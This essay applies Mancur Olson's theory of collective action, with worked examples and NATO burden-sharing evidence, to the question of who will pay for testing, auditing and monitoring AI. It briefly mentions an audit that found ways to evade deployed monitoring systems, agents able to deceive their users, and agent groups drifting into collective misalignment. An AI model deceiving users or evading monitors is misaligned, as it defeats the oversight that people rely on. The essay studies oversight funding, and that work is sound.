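# Whether governments, AI developers and other large stakeholders will pay for society's oversight of AI

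## What oversight capacity is and why most people leave it to others

Overseeing artificial intelligence means finding out what AI systems are doing and acting on the findings. It includes testing a model before its release, inspecting the company that built it, and measuring what happens to jobs or public offices once millions of people use it. Oversight costs money, and nearly everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. A citizen who paid for a share would hardly notice the benefit of that payment, so most citizens leave it to others. Will someone with more at stake, perhaps a government or an AI developer, pay on everyone's behalf? Much of the theory for answering that comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which he asked when people who share an interest will act on it.

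Oversight capacity means the people, tools, data and access that let a society learn what AI systems are doing and act on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the oversight of AI research, and separates the capacity from the oversight an organisation achieves. A company with enough reviewers and good tools may still skip the review to save money, or out of negligence. Money buys the capacity, but using it depends on other things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several: the overseers' authority to intervene, their skills, their willingness to take the risk, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination where several people share the job.

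### Why obedient systems still need watching

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which means making an AI system do what its users or designers intend. If that research succeeded completely, there might seem to be little left to oversee.

Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers bid for posted jobs, gave some of its workers an AI tool that writes cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch, and found that access made letters fit the job posts more closely. A well-fitted letter had been a sign of a good worker, but after the launch the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead.

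How much was lost depends on how useful the letters had been to employers in choosing workers. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates a model of such a market as it stood before language models, then simulates one in which workers can send no written signal and can only name a price. Hiring becomes far less meritocratic in the simulation, because able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs and often need a strong signal to compete with people who can bid lower. This is an extreme case, since real employers can still look at work histories. Neither study's results depend on a tool disobeying anyone.

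Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a guarantee about each AI system does not carry over to many systems interacting with people and institutions. In one of Großmann's examples, anyone could always send a public agency hundreds of comments or applications, but the work involved kept the numbers down. AI removes that work, so an agency set up to handle what people write themselves may receive more than it can process, even though every assistant did as its user asked.

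Interaction among AI systems makes the problem worse. Agents without individual biases can develop strong collective ones, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026). In its hypothetical example, AI agents in a prediction market herd toward early signals and suppress minority views. In the experiments of *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that held acceptable positions when questioned alone could settle on the opposite positions as a group because each leaned toward the majority, a shift that a safety test of one agent at a time would miss.

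The evidence is not conclusive. Großmann concedes that the studies of agent groups define alignment differently and that none showed that its agents were perfectly aligned at the start. Großmann also discusses Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate. The experience of Freelancer.com's employers, who found another signal, somewhat supports that view. But employers see the results of their own hiring, whereas a labour ministry learns about a market-wide change only if somebody measures it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also judge the alignment of individual systems "not sufficient", because they worry that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in the longer run.

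### The components of oversight capacity

Tests before public release are the most familiar component of oversight capacity. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, runs them on leading systems. Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a test question tells the best models apart only if it is about as hard as those models can manage, so each time models improve, somebody must pay scarce experts for harder questions. The tests can also come late because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight.

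Audits of developers go beyond the model to examine the practices around it. Großmann cites a 2026 audit in which Rein and Kaufman examined monitoring systems already in use and found gaps in coverage and ways to evade them. Auditors could also check some of the quantities that Chan and colleagues propose, such as how often a company lets AI make high-stakes research decisions or how researchers divide their time.

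Once a system is in use, someone has to monitor it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 tools built to MCP, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. An agent's tools limit what it can do. For example, an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot itself act on the world. Counting the available tools and tracking who uses them can therefore give early warning of changes, such as a change in what criminals can do.

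Incident records preserve what went wrong, so that people can learn from it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses 1,901 recorded AI incidents to examine what companies disclose to investors. One company's annual filing of January 2024 warned that its AI tools might harm "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns", and an outsider can use incident records to investigate which of those harms have occurred. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) attributes the safety of dangerous industries more to such channels for reporting, contesting and learning from mistakes than to the absence of mistakes.

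The remaining component is measuring AI's effects on jobs, markets and public decisions. The Singapore Consensus describes these effects as diffuse and difficult to study. The cover-letter study, a small example of such measurement, took three economists, application-level data from Freelancer.com, and money from a research foundation at Yale.

### What a payer can keep private

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the resources that go into safety work from the knowledge it produces. Computing power, research money and specialised staff are private goods. An expert who spends the week on one model cannot spend it on another, and the employer can refuse to lend the expert out. A firm can also use intellectual property to keep knowledge, such as a new safety method, to itself for a time, but that knowledge tends to spread through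 the field eventually.

Whoever commissions a test, an audit or a monitoring system can usually keep the results private, and some secrecy is useful. Developers can train a model on leaked test questions, so Esposito and Zhang would keep the questions in current use secret but publish the procedures for writing and scoring them. Chan and colleagues would show certain measures only to auditors or governments, to protect commercially sensitive information or staff privacy. Victims and journalists can report visible accidents, but they may never learn of a failure inside a company. Effects on jobs and markets fall on the public, but private platforms often hold the data that reveal them. The 52% figure, for example, could be calculated only because Freelancer.com shared its data.

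This matters because developers, consumers, funders and regulators all rely on the same evaluations, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes as shared infrastructure. The paper also notes that regulators cannot observe a developer's capabilities directly. They work from public scores, audits, incident reports and the press.

No payer can keep the protection itself private. If a test leads a developer to repair a dangerous model, people who paid nothing for the test are as safe as those who paid for it.

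### Public goods and free-riding

A public good benefits people who did not pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves it available to others. Clean air and national defence are the usual examples. Olson required only the first property. By his definition, a good is public for a group if nobody can feasibly withhold it from some members once others have it. The same good can be public for one group and private for another. Olson's example is a parade, which people in tall buildings along the route can watch for free, while others have to buy a seat in the stands.

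A free rider benefits from such a good and lets others pay for it. Suppose a testing service costs 500 and is worth 2 to each of 1,000 people. If each person paid 0.50, each would come out 1.50 ahead. But suppose also that each contribution buys a proportionate share of the service, so one person's 0.50 buys a thousandth of it, worth 0.002 to that person. If the other 999 pay, someone who keeps the 0.50 comes out 1.998 ahead, while someone who pays it comes out 1.50 ahead. If none of the others pay, contributing means giving up 0.50 for a return of 0.002. Each person is better off keeping the money in both cases, so nobody pays, and together they forgo a net gain of 1,500.

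Olson argued that even people who know a service will fail if nobody pays for it have little reason to pay, because in a large group the loss of one payer goes unnoticed and drives nobody else away. He also thought loyalty was not enough. A state can call on patriotism and a common culture but still has to tax, and he wrote that no major state in modern history had managed to support itself on voluntary dues. This is strong evidence about paying for governments, but it does not settle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that large numbers of people who barely know one another do often act collectively, and motives other than self-interest are one possible explanation.

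Companies face a version of the same problem. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the best investment in test quality for society is the one that maximizes total value minus cost. A private producer also maximizes value minus cost, but counts only a fraction of the value because the rest goes to people who never pay. If that fraction were a tenth, the producer would stop investing when another pound spent on better tests would still bring society ten pounds of benefit.

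### Olson's three kinds of group

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that large groups find it harder to cooperate than small ones. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, he wrote, because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out. A thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Olson later turned this observation into a classification of groups.

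In a privileged group, at least one member gains more from the good than its total cost. If the service in the example were worth 600 to one person and still 2 to everyone else, that person could pay the entire 500 and finish 100 ahead, and the other 999 would ride free. Olson called this outcome a presumption. If several members could each afford to pay alone, each might wait for one of the others, though he doubted that they would all wait forever.

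An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for people to notice who is paying. Suppose five organisations each value the service at 150. None will pay 500 alone, but together they can pay 100 each and gain 50 each. If one drops out, the remaining four can pay 125 each and still gain 25, so each of the five has a reason to try to be the one that drops out. If two drop out, the other three would have to pay about 167 each for something worth 150, and the service ends. Olson concluded that such a group may or may not get its good, and that it will get none without some coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the payers cannot easily punish a free rider, because they would harm themselves by withdrawing.

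The original 1,000 people form a latent group, which is a group so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone. Such a group acts only if somebody adds what Olson called a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. The clearest example is taxation backed by law.

A whole society looks like a latent group, and Olson would probably have expected it to behave like one. He thought that the goods large groups want nearly always cost more than any one member's share of the benefit, but he presented this as an empirical hypothesis that might have exceptions. He also thought that a group is more likely to obtain a good if its members have very unequal interests in it than if a group of the same size has equal interests. Interests in AI oversight are very unequal, since its beneficiaries range from individual citizens to great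 powers and some of the world's largest companies. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states might act as a privileged group for AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but incidentally protect others. They add that great powers acting separately could also intensify the race to build more capable systems, which would undo part of the benefit.

### Who might pay

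Governments can use taxes to make a latent group pay for oversight. They have funded the AI Security Institute this way, and it also funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already hold much of the data and access that oversight needs, and OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A disaster at one firm would make the public lose trust in all of them, a danger that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Each firm would prefer the others to pay to prevent it, but industry bodies could pool their members' money. Insurers that cover AI companies would owe money after an accident, so they have a reason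 to spend on preventing one. Philanthropic funders have no comparable sum at risk and pay because their donors care about the result.

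## When one actor gains enough to pay alone

The testing service in the earlier example had a single price of 500, so a payer could only buy it or go without. But most oversight can be bought in different amounts. A government can fund five testers or fifty, and can audit a developer once or every month. An actor who might pay alone therefore has to decide whether any amount is worth paying for and, if so, how much to buy. Olson treated these as separate questions.

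### Olson's condition

Let G be the money spent on a public good, B(G) the benefit to the whole group, and f one actor's stake, or share of that benefit. If the actor pays alone, it gives up G and receives fB(G), so paying makes sense if fB(G) is greater than G for some amount G. Olson wrote the same condition as a requirement that the stake exceed the ratio of the total cost to the group's total benefit. For example, an actor with a tenth of the benefit will pay alone only if the group's total benefit is more than ten times the cost.

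Once the actor has decided to pay, it keeps adding money as long as the next pound returns more than a pound to the actor itself. The next pound brings the group a marginal benefit of B′(G), but the actor gets only the fraction f of that, so it stops where fB′(G) = 1. The group would do best if the actor continued until B′(G) = 1. Like the private test producer in Esposito and Zhang's model, the actor stops too early, so even a privileged group gets too little of the good. For example, an actor that gets half the benefit stops when another pound would still bring the group two pounds.

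The other members don't make up the shortfall, because they already benefit from what the largest payer has bought. Suppose the largest payer receives half of the group's benefit and the next largest member receives three tenths. When the largest payer stops, another pound would bring the group two pounds of benefit. The next member would receive 60 pence of that, less than the pound it would spend, so it adds nothing. Members with smaller stakes have even less reason to pay. Olson showed that voluntary payment reaches the best amount only if the members divide the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they divide its benefit.

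### A worked example

Suppose spending G on oversight brings society a total benefit of 2K√G, with K = 10. Spending 25 brings a benefit of 100 and spending 100 brings 200, so four times the money buys twice the benefit. The marginal benefit is K/√G, which falls to one when G reaches K², or 100. Society therefore does best by spending 100, for a net gain of 100.

An actor with stake f stops spending where fK/√G = 1, so it spends f²K². The table compares a government that receives half of the benefit with a company that receives a fifth.

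| Who decides | Spending | Benefit to everyone | Net gain to everyone | Payer's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone (stake of one half) | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Company alone (stake of one fifth) | 4 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Best amount for society | 100 | 200 | 100 | depends on who pays |

The government buys only a quarter of the best amount, but this delivers three quarters of the possible net gain, because the first part of the spending does the most good.

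The square in f²K² comes from the square root in the benefit curve, and a different curve would give a different rule. If the marginal benefit were 100/G, the best amount would still be 100, but the government would spend 50 and the company 20, in proportion to their stakes. There may also be no shortfall. If oversight required a single secure facility that cost 100 and was useless until complete, any actor whose own benefit exceeded 100 would pay for the whole facility.

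Indivisible costs of this sort more often discourage an actor from paying alone. Olson expected the first unit of nearly every collective good to be expensive, either for technical reasons or because somebody has to set up an organisation first. An AI tester, for example, has to hire specialists and negotiate access to a model before running a single test. Suppose this preparation costs 10. Because that cost is fixed, it doesn't change how much a payer spends afterwards, but it can change whether an actor pays at all. The government still pays, since its gain only falls from 25 to 15, but the company pays nothing because its gain of 4 would become a loss of 6. With these numbers, an actor needs a stake of at least about 0.32 to start paying. If nobody has one, and nobody organises a joint effort, society gets no oversight and forgoes a net gain of 90.

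A donor who covered only the start-up cost of 10 could make a large difference here, because the company would then spend its 4. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira's *A Theory of the Critical Mass* describes two roles that a small group of committed contributors can play. They tend to provide the good for everyone else when each further contribution adds less than the one before. If early contributions instead make later ones more valuable, the group may pay to get things started and so draw in many others.

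*Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2007) reports an experiment on whether people with a large stake pay as the theory expects. Participants were in groups of three. Each member received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and could keep them or put them into a common project. In ordinary groups, every token in the project paid half a token to each member, so a self-interested member would keep everything. In privileged groups, one member instead received one and a half tokens for every token in the project, so that member would do best by contributing all 20.

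Privileged groups contributed an average of 26.04 of their 60 tokens, compared with 12.63 in ordinary groups. Nearly all of the difference came from the member with the large stake, since the other two gave about as little as people in ordinary groups did. The high-stake member gave an average of 17.03 of their 20 tokens, and tended to give less after a round in which the others had given little. By holding tokens back, these members gave up some of their own earnings, apparently in response to free-riding. Olson's condition doesn't account for this reaction.

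Reuben and Riedl also ran versions in which members could pay to fine one another. Average contributions then rose to 47.19 tokens in ordinary groups but only to 37.08 in privileged ones, though the gap between those averages could be due to chance. The difference was clearer among low-stake members, whose average contribution rose by 4.82 tokens in privileged groups and 11.52 in ordinary groups. One possible reason is that a large contribution from someone who profits by it does not look generous, so the others feel little obligation to match it. Groups of three people in a laboratory are very different from governments and AI companies, but the result suggests that a dominant payer may not find it easy to shame or press the others into contributing.

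### When several actors could each pay

Now suppose two governments each have a stake of one half, and one oversight programme is enough for both. Ignoring the start-up cost, a government that pays spends 25, receives 50 and ends up 25 ahead. A government that waits while the other pays ends up 50 ahead. If neither pays, both get nothing, and if both pay, the second programme adds no benefit.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. It has two stable outcomes in which exactly one government pays, and each government prefers the one in which the other pays. It also has an outcome in which both decide at random whether to pay. A government will do that only if paying and waiting are worth the same to it, which happens when the other has a 50% chance of paying. The chance that neither pays is then 25%. With the start-up cost of 10, a payer gains only 15, so each government pays 30% of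 the time and the chance that neither pays rises to 49%.

In theory, the more actors there are who gain enough to pay alone, the more likely it is that none of them will. If paying costs each actor half of what the good is worth to it, the chance that nobody pays rises from 25% with two actors to about 42% with five. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but typically do not find that the group goes without the good more often.

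The candidates for funding AI oversight are far from equal, and theory gives the strange result that the player with the higher cost can be more likely to pay. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, considered two players who each gain 100 from a good, which one can provide for 50 and the other for 10. In the equilibrium where both leave the decision to chance, each player's probability of paying must make the other indifferent between paying and waiting. The low-cost player will be tempted to wait only if the high-cost player is very likely to pay, so the high-cost player pays 90% of the time and the low-cost player only 50%. Diekmann compared this to three bystanders watching someone drown, where, under the theory, the two who cannot swim would be expected to jump in.

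Students at the University of Mannheim did almost the opposite when Diekmann gave them the choice. In the low-cost role 95% chose to pay, and in the high-cost role only 19% did. This is closer to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people coordinate on whichever solution stands out, here the one in which the strongest player acts. The pattern was weaker in groups of five. When one player had a cost of 40 and the other four had costs of 50, only 30% of students in the stronger role chose to pay, about the same as when all five had equal costs. That advantage was much smaller than with costs of 10 and 50, so the experiment does not show whether a player with an obvious advantage would also pay in a larger group. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, were more optimistic about unequal groups.

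These games allow only one decision, whereas a government that declines to pay this year can pay next year. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) models this waiting. Everyone in the model knows everyone else's costs and benefits, and everyone suffers while the job remains undone. If the waiting could go on forever, any of the candidates might end up volunteering, but a final date determines which one does.

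Suppose that a programme to monitor AI's effects on jobs costs 10 to set up and will be useful for the next ten years. It is worth 5 a year to a labour ministry and 2.50 a year to a university. The ministry would still find it worth paying with a little over two years left, but the university would need more than four. Once fewer than four years remain, the ministry knows that the university will never pay, so it pays at once. Shortly before that date, the university will wait, because the ministry is about to pay. The ministry can foresee this, so it has no reason to hold out. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, so the ministry pays at the start. Other things being equal, the actor that pays is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the longest time over which to benefit, or the least patience.

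Unfortunately for oversight, people do not seem to follow the reasoning that would lead the actor with most to gain to pay without delay. *Volunteering a Public Service* (Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, 2001) tested this prediction and found that participants did not treat it as the obvious way to play. Their choices looked more like those of people who could not predict what the others would do and were making the best of it. Some theoretical work also casts doubt on the prediction. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace let players revise their choices over time, with occasional errors, and found that the long-run volunteer may be a dependable player with relatively high costs. *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* adds that candidates may prefer not to learn what the job would cost them. A ministry that behaved this way would put off estimating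 the price of a monitoring programme.

Bilodeau and Slivinski's result also assumes that every candidate would rather have anyone else do the job than do it themselves. They point out that this assumption can fail when candidates care how the job is done, and that someone may then run for department chair just to keep a rival out. Similarly, an AI developer might fund audits early to head off stricter ones designed by a regulator.

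### Whether larger groups do worse

Olson gave three reasons to expect less from larger groups. Each member receives a smaller fraction of the benefit, any small set of members is less likely to gain enough to make paying worthwhile, and organising the group costs more.

But a member's fraction can shrink while its benefit stays the same. In the square-root example, the government received half of 20√G, which is 10√G. Suppose AI spreads to many more people, who all benefit from the same oversight, and the total benefit grows to 100√G. The government's fraction falls to a tenth, but its own benefit is still 10√G, so it still spends 25.

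Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, built their objection to Olson on this point. They argued that the effect of group size depends on whether the cost of a good rises with the number of people who use it. A bridge costs the same however many people cross it, so someone who wants it enough to build it has no reason to care who else will cross. A larger group is more likely to get such a good because it is more likely to include someone with both the interest and the money. If one person in a hundred would pay, the chance of finding a payer is about 10% in a group of 10 and about 60% in a group of 100, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to contain one.

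A larger group may need fewer contributors than a smaller one. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer users who want a $125 software package and would give $5 each on average. If everyone would give the same amount, 25 people have to contribute. If some would give more than others, the 20 most willing might be enough in a group of 100, and the 16 most willing in a group of 10,000, because the larger group contains more unusually generous people.

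Olson noticed that a large group could have a fixed-cost good, but in a footnote he dismissed the case as "empirically trivial". He added that the supply would in any case fall far below the best amount, and the example supports him on this point. When the total benefit is 100√G, the best spending is 2,500, so the government's 25 has fallen from a quarter of the best amount to a hundredth. A large society may therefore be more likely than a small group to get some oversight, but still fall much further short of what it needs.

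Where costs do rise with the number of users, Olson's pessimism holds. Oliver and Marwell's example is a department whose members share computer terminals, with one terminal for every two people. A $500 terminal improves its buyer's access by a tenth in a department of 10, but by only a hundredth in a department of 100. To gain from buying one alone, a member would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one.

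Testing a model before release costs much the same whether a million people or a billion will use it, but investigating incidents and measuring effects on jobs cost more as AI spreads to more workplaces and countries. If wider use doubled the price of each unit of oversight in the square-root example, the government would spend 12.50 and get a quarter of the oversight it had before. If the price doubled again, its gain would fall to 6.25, less than the start-up cost of 10, and it would stop paying. A single actor is therefore more likely to pay for model tests than for monitoring AI across an economy, unless its own benefit grows along with the cost.

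Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, change a different assumption. Olson treated each further unit of effort as equally burdensome. Esteban and Ray let the burden rise, as it does when people give up their evenings and the tenth hour in a week is harder to give than the first. In their model, groups compete for mutually exclusive outcomes, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A large group can spread the work so that no member has to give the hardest hours. If the burden of each further unit rises at least in proportion to effort, the larger group is more likely to win, even when its members have to divide a fixed prize.

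This effect matters more for political campaigns about oversight than for the oversight itself. Many citizens who each give an hour might outweigh a few companies in a dispute over a testing law. But Esteban and Ray expect the effect to be weaker where wealthy groups give money instead of time, and governments and large AI companies mostly contribute money. The model also assumes that no one is willing to provide the whole good alone. And a group can't keep dividing the work into smaller pieces, because each citizen first has to learn what the dispute is about, however little time they then give.

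Organisation can help where no single payer exists. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that succeed only if a certain fraction of members take part, each at a private cost that others cannot see. As such a group grows, its chance of success may fall towards zero whether or not it is organised. But the chance falls much more slowly in a well-designed organisation, and even a very large group can keep a substantial chance of success.

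## How the burden is shared, and what happens when the largest payer leaves

When the government and the company in the earlier example both benefit from the same oversight programme, the government pays for all of it and the company gets its fifth of the benefit for free. Economists call this the exploitation hypothesis, the general claim that actors with larger stakes or resources bear a disproportionate share of a public good's cost. The name is a little misleading, because nobody forces the large actor to pay and it still comes out ahead. But when a society's oversight depends on one large payer, it matters what the others would do if that payer left.

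### How allies react to one another

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this reasoning to military alliances, whose members all benefit when their combined forces deter an attack. Their main tool was the reaction curve, which shows how much one member will spend for each amount the others might spend. The company in the earlier example would spend 4 alone, 3 if others spent 1, and nothing if they spent 4 or more. The government would spend 25 alone, and its curve falls in the same way. The only pair of amounts that neither wants to change is 25 from the government and nothing from the company.

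Olson and Zeckhauser described two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, in the same position. As an ally, Big Atlantis spends until the two countries together have as much defence as it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wanted, so Little Atlantis buys none.

The result is less extreme if a country spends part of what it saves from free defence on more defence. But the burden still isn't proportional to size. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and income per head, and provides twice as much of their common defence. Another unit of defence would cost either country the same, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people there. Either Big Atlantis will want to add more or Little Atlantis will want to cut back, so Big Atlantis ends up paying more than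 two thirds of the total.

The paper makes an exception for all-out war and extreme insecurity, when a country may spend everything it saves on more defence. Britain, for instance, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 as American mobilisation strengthened its side.

Large members are also in a weak bargaining position. A big country that threatens to stop contributing has more to lose than its small allies if it carries out the threat, because it values the common defence most, and it could hope to gain only a small extra contribution from each of them.

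### The evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the hypothesis on the 1964 defence budgets of 14 NATO members. The United States had by far the largest economy and spent 9.0% of its output on defence, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, more than any ally except the United States. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.490, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Chance alone would produce a correlation that high less than one time in twenty. Leaving Portugal out would raise the 1964 correlation to about 0.73. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635.

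Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The forces it raised for that fight could also strengthen NATO, but Portugal had a reason to pay for them that its allies did not share. Such a private co-benefit, a gain that only the contributor receives, makes a small member contribute more. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that some suspicion and disagreement among allies can leave an alliance with larger forces.

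A correlation between size and spending does not prove free-riding, since large countries also tend to have wider military interests. Stronger evidence comes from NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. Each member paid an agreed percentage of every bill, so a member with a 5% share got a pound's worth of facilities for 5 pence and had less reason to hold back. The correlation between national income and the share of it spent on these facilities was −0.538, meaning that smaller economies tended to spend a larger share. Belgium's national income was about a forty-sixth of the American figure, but it paid about an eighth as much. The cost-sharing rule may not explain the whole difference, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries.

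The 1964 pattern did not last. Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* found almost no evidence that rich allies carried the defence burden of poor ones between 1999 and 2009, though some appeared in 2010. By 2026 the countries closest to Russia were spending the largest shares of their output on defence. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, gives NATO's estimates as 5.33% for Lithuania, 5.11% for Estonia and 4.92% for Latvia. The United States spent 3.17% and Germany 2.69%, according to *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026), a report by the Lithuanian news outlet Lrytas. The United States still expected to spend the most money, about $850 billion, compared with $634 billion for all the European allies and Canada combined.

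Defence budgets also leave out part of what allies contribute. Kim and Sandler's *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020* (2024) adds foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to military spending because both can prevent conflicts that would affect the alliance. A similar account of AI oversight would have to include the data and staff time developers provide, as well as money.

These rankings don't show whether one ally spends less because another spends more. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimated for 27 allies that if all the others permanently raised their spending by 1%, an ally cut its own by 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years. This is a small amount of money compared with the others' increase. For example, an ally that spent 5 billion while the others spent 100 billion would cut at most about 16 million after the others added 1 billion.

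*The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) found a response in the opposite direction. When American military spending rose by one percentage point of output, other NATO members raised theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 points over the next four years. The two studies use different methods and examine different kinds of increase, so their results don't cancel out. Together they make it unlikely that allies simply replace or withdraw money pound for pound.

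### Who pays in a group of three

The standard model of voluntary payment comes from a 1986 paper by Ted Bergstrom, Larry Blume and Hal Varian. In it, each actor divides its income between its own use and a public good, taking the others' contributions as given, and everyone benefits from the total contributed. In *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, Buchholz and Sandler (2016) give an example with three actors whose incomes are 1, 2 and 3. Each wants to maximize x × G, where x is the money it keeps and G is the total spent on the good.

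An actor gains by moving a small amount from x to G as long as x is larger than G, so a contributor stops when the two are equal. If the two richer actors both contribute, each therefore keeps an amount equal to G. Their combined income of 5 has to cover those two amounts and G, so G is 5/3. The poorest actor contributes nothing because its income of 1 is already less than 5/3.

| Actor | Income | Contribution | Share of income contributed |
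|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 2 | 1/3 | 17% |
| Richest | 3 | 4/3 | 44% |

The group does best by spending 3 on the good, half of its combined income of 6. Another unit of the good is worth x/G to each actor, where x is the money that actor keeps and G is the group's total spending on the good. The group should keep adding units until these values sum to one, which happens when the actors together keep as much as they spend.

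Contributions depend on more than income, and Buchholz and Sandler show that the poorest actor can contribute the most if it cares the most about the good. In their example, the actor with an income of 1 cares about the good as before, the second cares much less and the richest less still. The poorest then contributes 2/5, the second 1/5 and the richest nothing. This resembles the Baltic states' position in NATO. A small country that feels especially exposed to AI accidents might likewise pay more for oversight than a larger one that doesn't.

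Differences in productivity can have the same effect. If all three care equally, but a pound from the poorest buys three times as much as a pound from the second and six times as much as a pound from the richest, the poorest spends 4/9 of its income and the richest again spends nothing. An AI developer may get more from each pound than an outside tester when it already has the data and access that the tester would have to negotiate for.

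### Why moving money may change nothing

Suppose the richest actor in the original example gives 0.2 units of its income to the second. The second now contributes about 0.53 instead of 0.33, and the richest contributes about 1.13 instead of 1.33. The total is still 5/3, and each keeps as much for its own use as before. Warr (1983) first proved this neutrality result in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*. It holds even when the contributors have different tastes.

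Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that the result holds only if the transfer takes place among contributors and leaves the same set of actors contributing. No contributor can lose more than it was giving, so the richest actor in the example can lose at most 4/3. Warr's proof does not extend directly to a group that pays voluntarily for several public goods at once, as the payers for AI tests, audits and incident records do.

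Neutrality explains crowding out, the fall in one party's contribution when another party contributes more. If a government taxes each of the two contributors 0.2 and spends the 0.4 on oversight, they cut their own contributions by 0.4 between them and total spending on oversight stays the same. If it instead takes the money from the poorest party, who was giving nothing, and spends 0.3 on oversight, the other two together cut their contributions by only 0.2 and the total rises by 0.1.

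The poorest actor is worse off after that tax, but it might gain if other equally poor actors were taxed too. With ten such actors, a tax of 0.05 on each would raise the total from 1.67 to 1.83, and all ten would gain. Faias and colleagues find more generally that moving income from non-contributors to contributors can benefit everyone. A government can therefore increase oversight by taxing the many people who would otherwise pay nothing, even if some existing funders then give less.

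### What remains after the largest payer leaves

If the richest of the three actors leaves and takes its income with it, the second raises its contribution from 1/3 to 1 and the poorest still gives nothing. The total falls from 5/3 to 1, so the second actor's increase replaces half of the lost 4/3.

The remaining actors would replace more of what the largest paid if more of them contributed. With incomes of 2, 2 and 3, the two smaller actors each give 1/4 and the largest gives 5/4. After the largest leaves, the other two raise their contributions to 2/3 each, and the increase replaces two thirds of its contribution.

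A very dominant payer is harder to replace. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) uses equivalent preferences for two actors and shows that the poorer gives nothing once the richer has more than twice its income. If their incomes are 1 and 6, the richer pays 3. When the richer leaves, the poorer starts to pay, but it gives only 0.5, a sixth of the loss. In the earlier oversight example, the company would replace 4 of the government's 25, or nothing if it had to meet the start-up cost of 10 itself.

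When other payers do replace lost funding, they also take time to do so, which matters in cases such as the American withdrawal from global health surveillance. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis found in NATO data from 1975 to 2021 that when the other allies' spending changed by 1%, an ally's own spending immediately changed by only 0.016%, far less than it did over 15 years. They studied increases, and allies might respond faster to a sudden cut, but an oversight programme could lose its staff long before other payers adjusted their budgets.

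Other payers may also increase their contributions before the largest one leaves. European allies and Canada raised their core defence spending by nearly 20% in 2025, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026). ICDS attributes the push for higher budgets both to the threat from Russia and to American demands that Europe take over more of its own defence. The timing suggests that pressure from a large payer can work better than Olson and Zeckhauser expected, though the Russian threat might have caused much of the increase anyway.

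### Why people don't fully offset one another

The neutrality result assumes that contributors care only about the total, not about who pays. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) argued that this assumption has untenable implications. Andreoni's *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) found that the model does not fit even the broadest facts about charity. The model predicts that the fraction of people who give will shrink towards zero as an economy grows, and Andreoni concluded that it needed to include other motives for giving.

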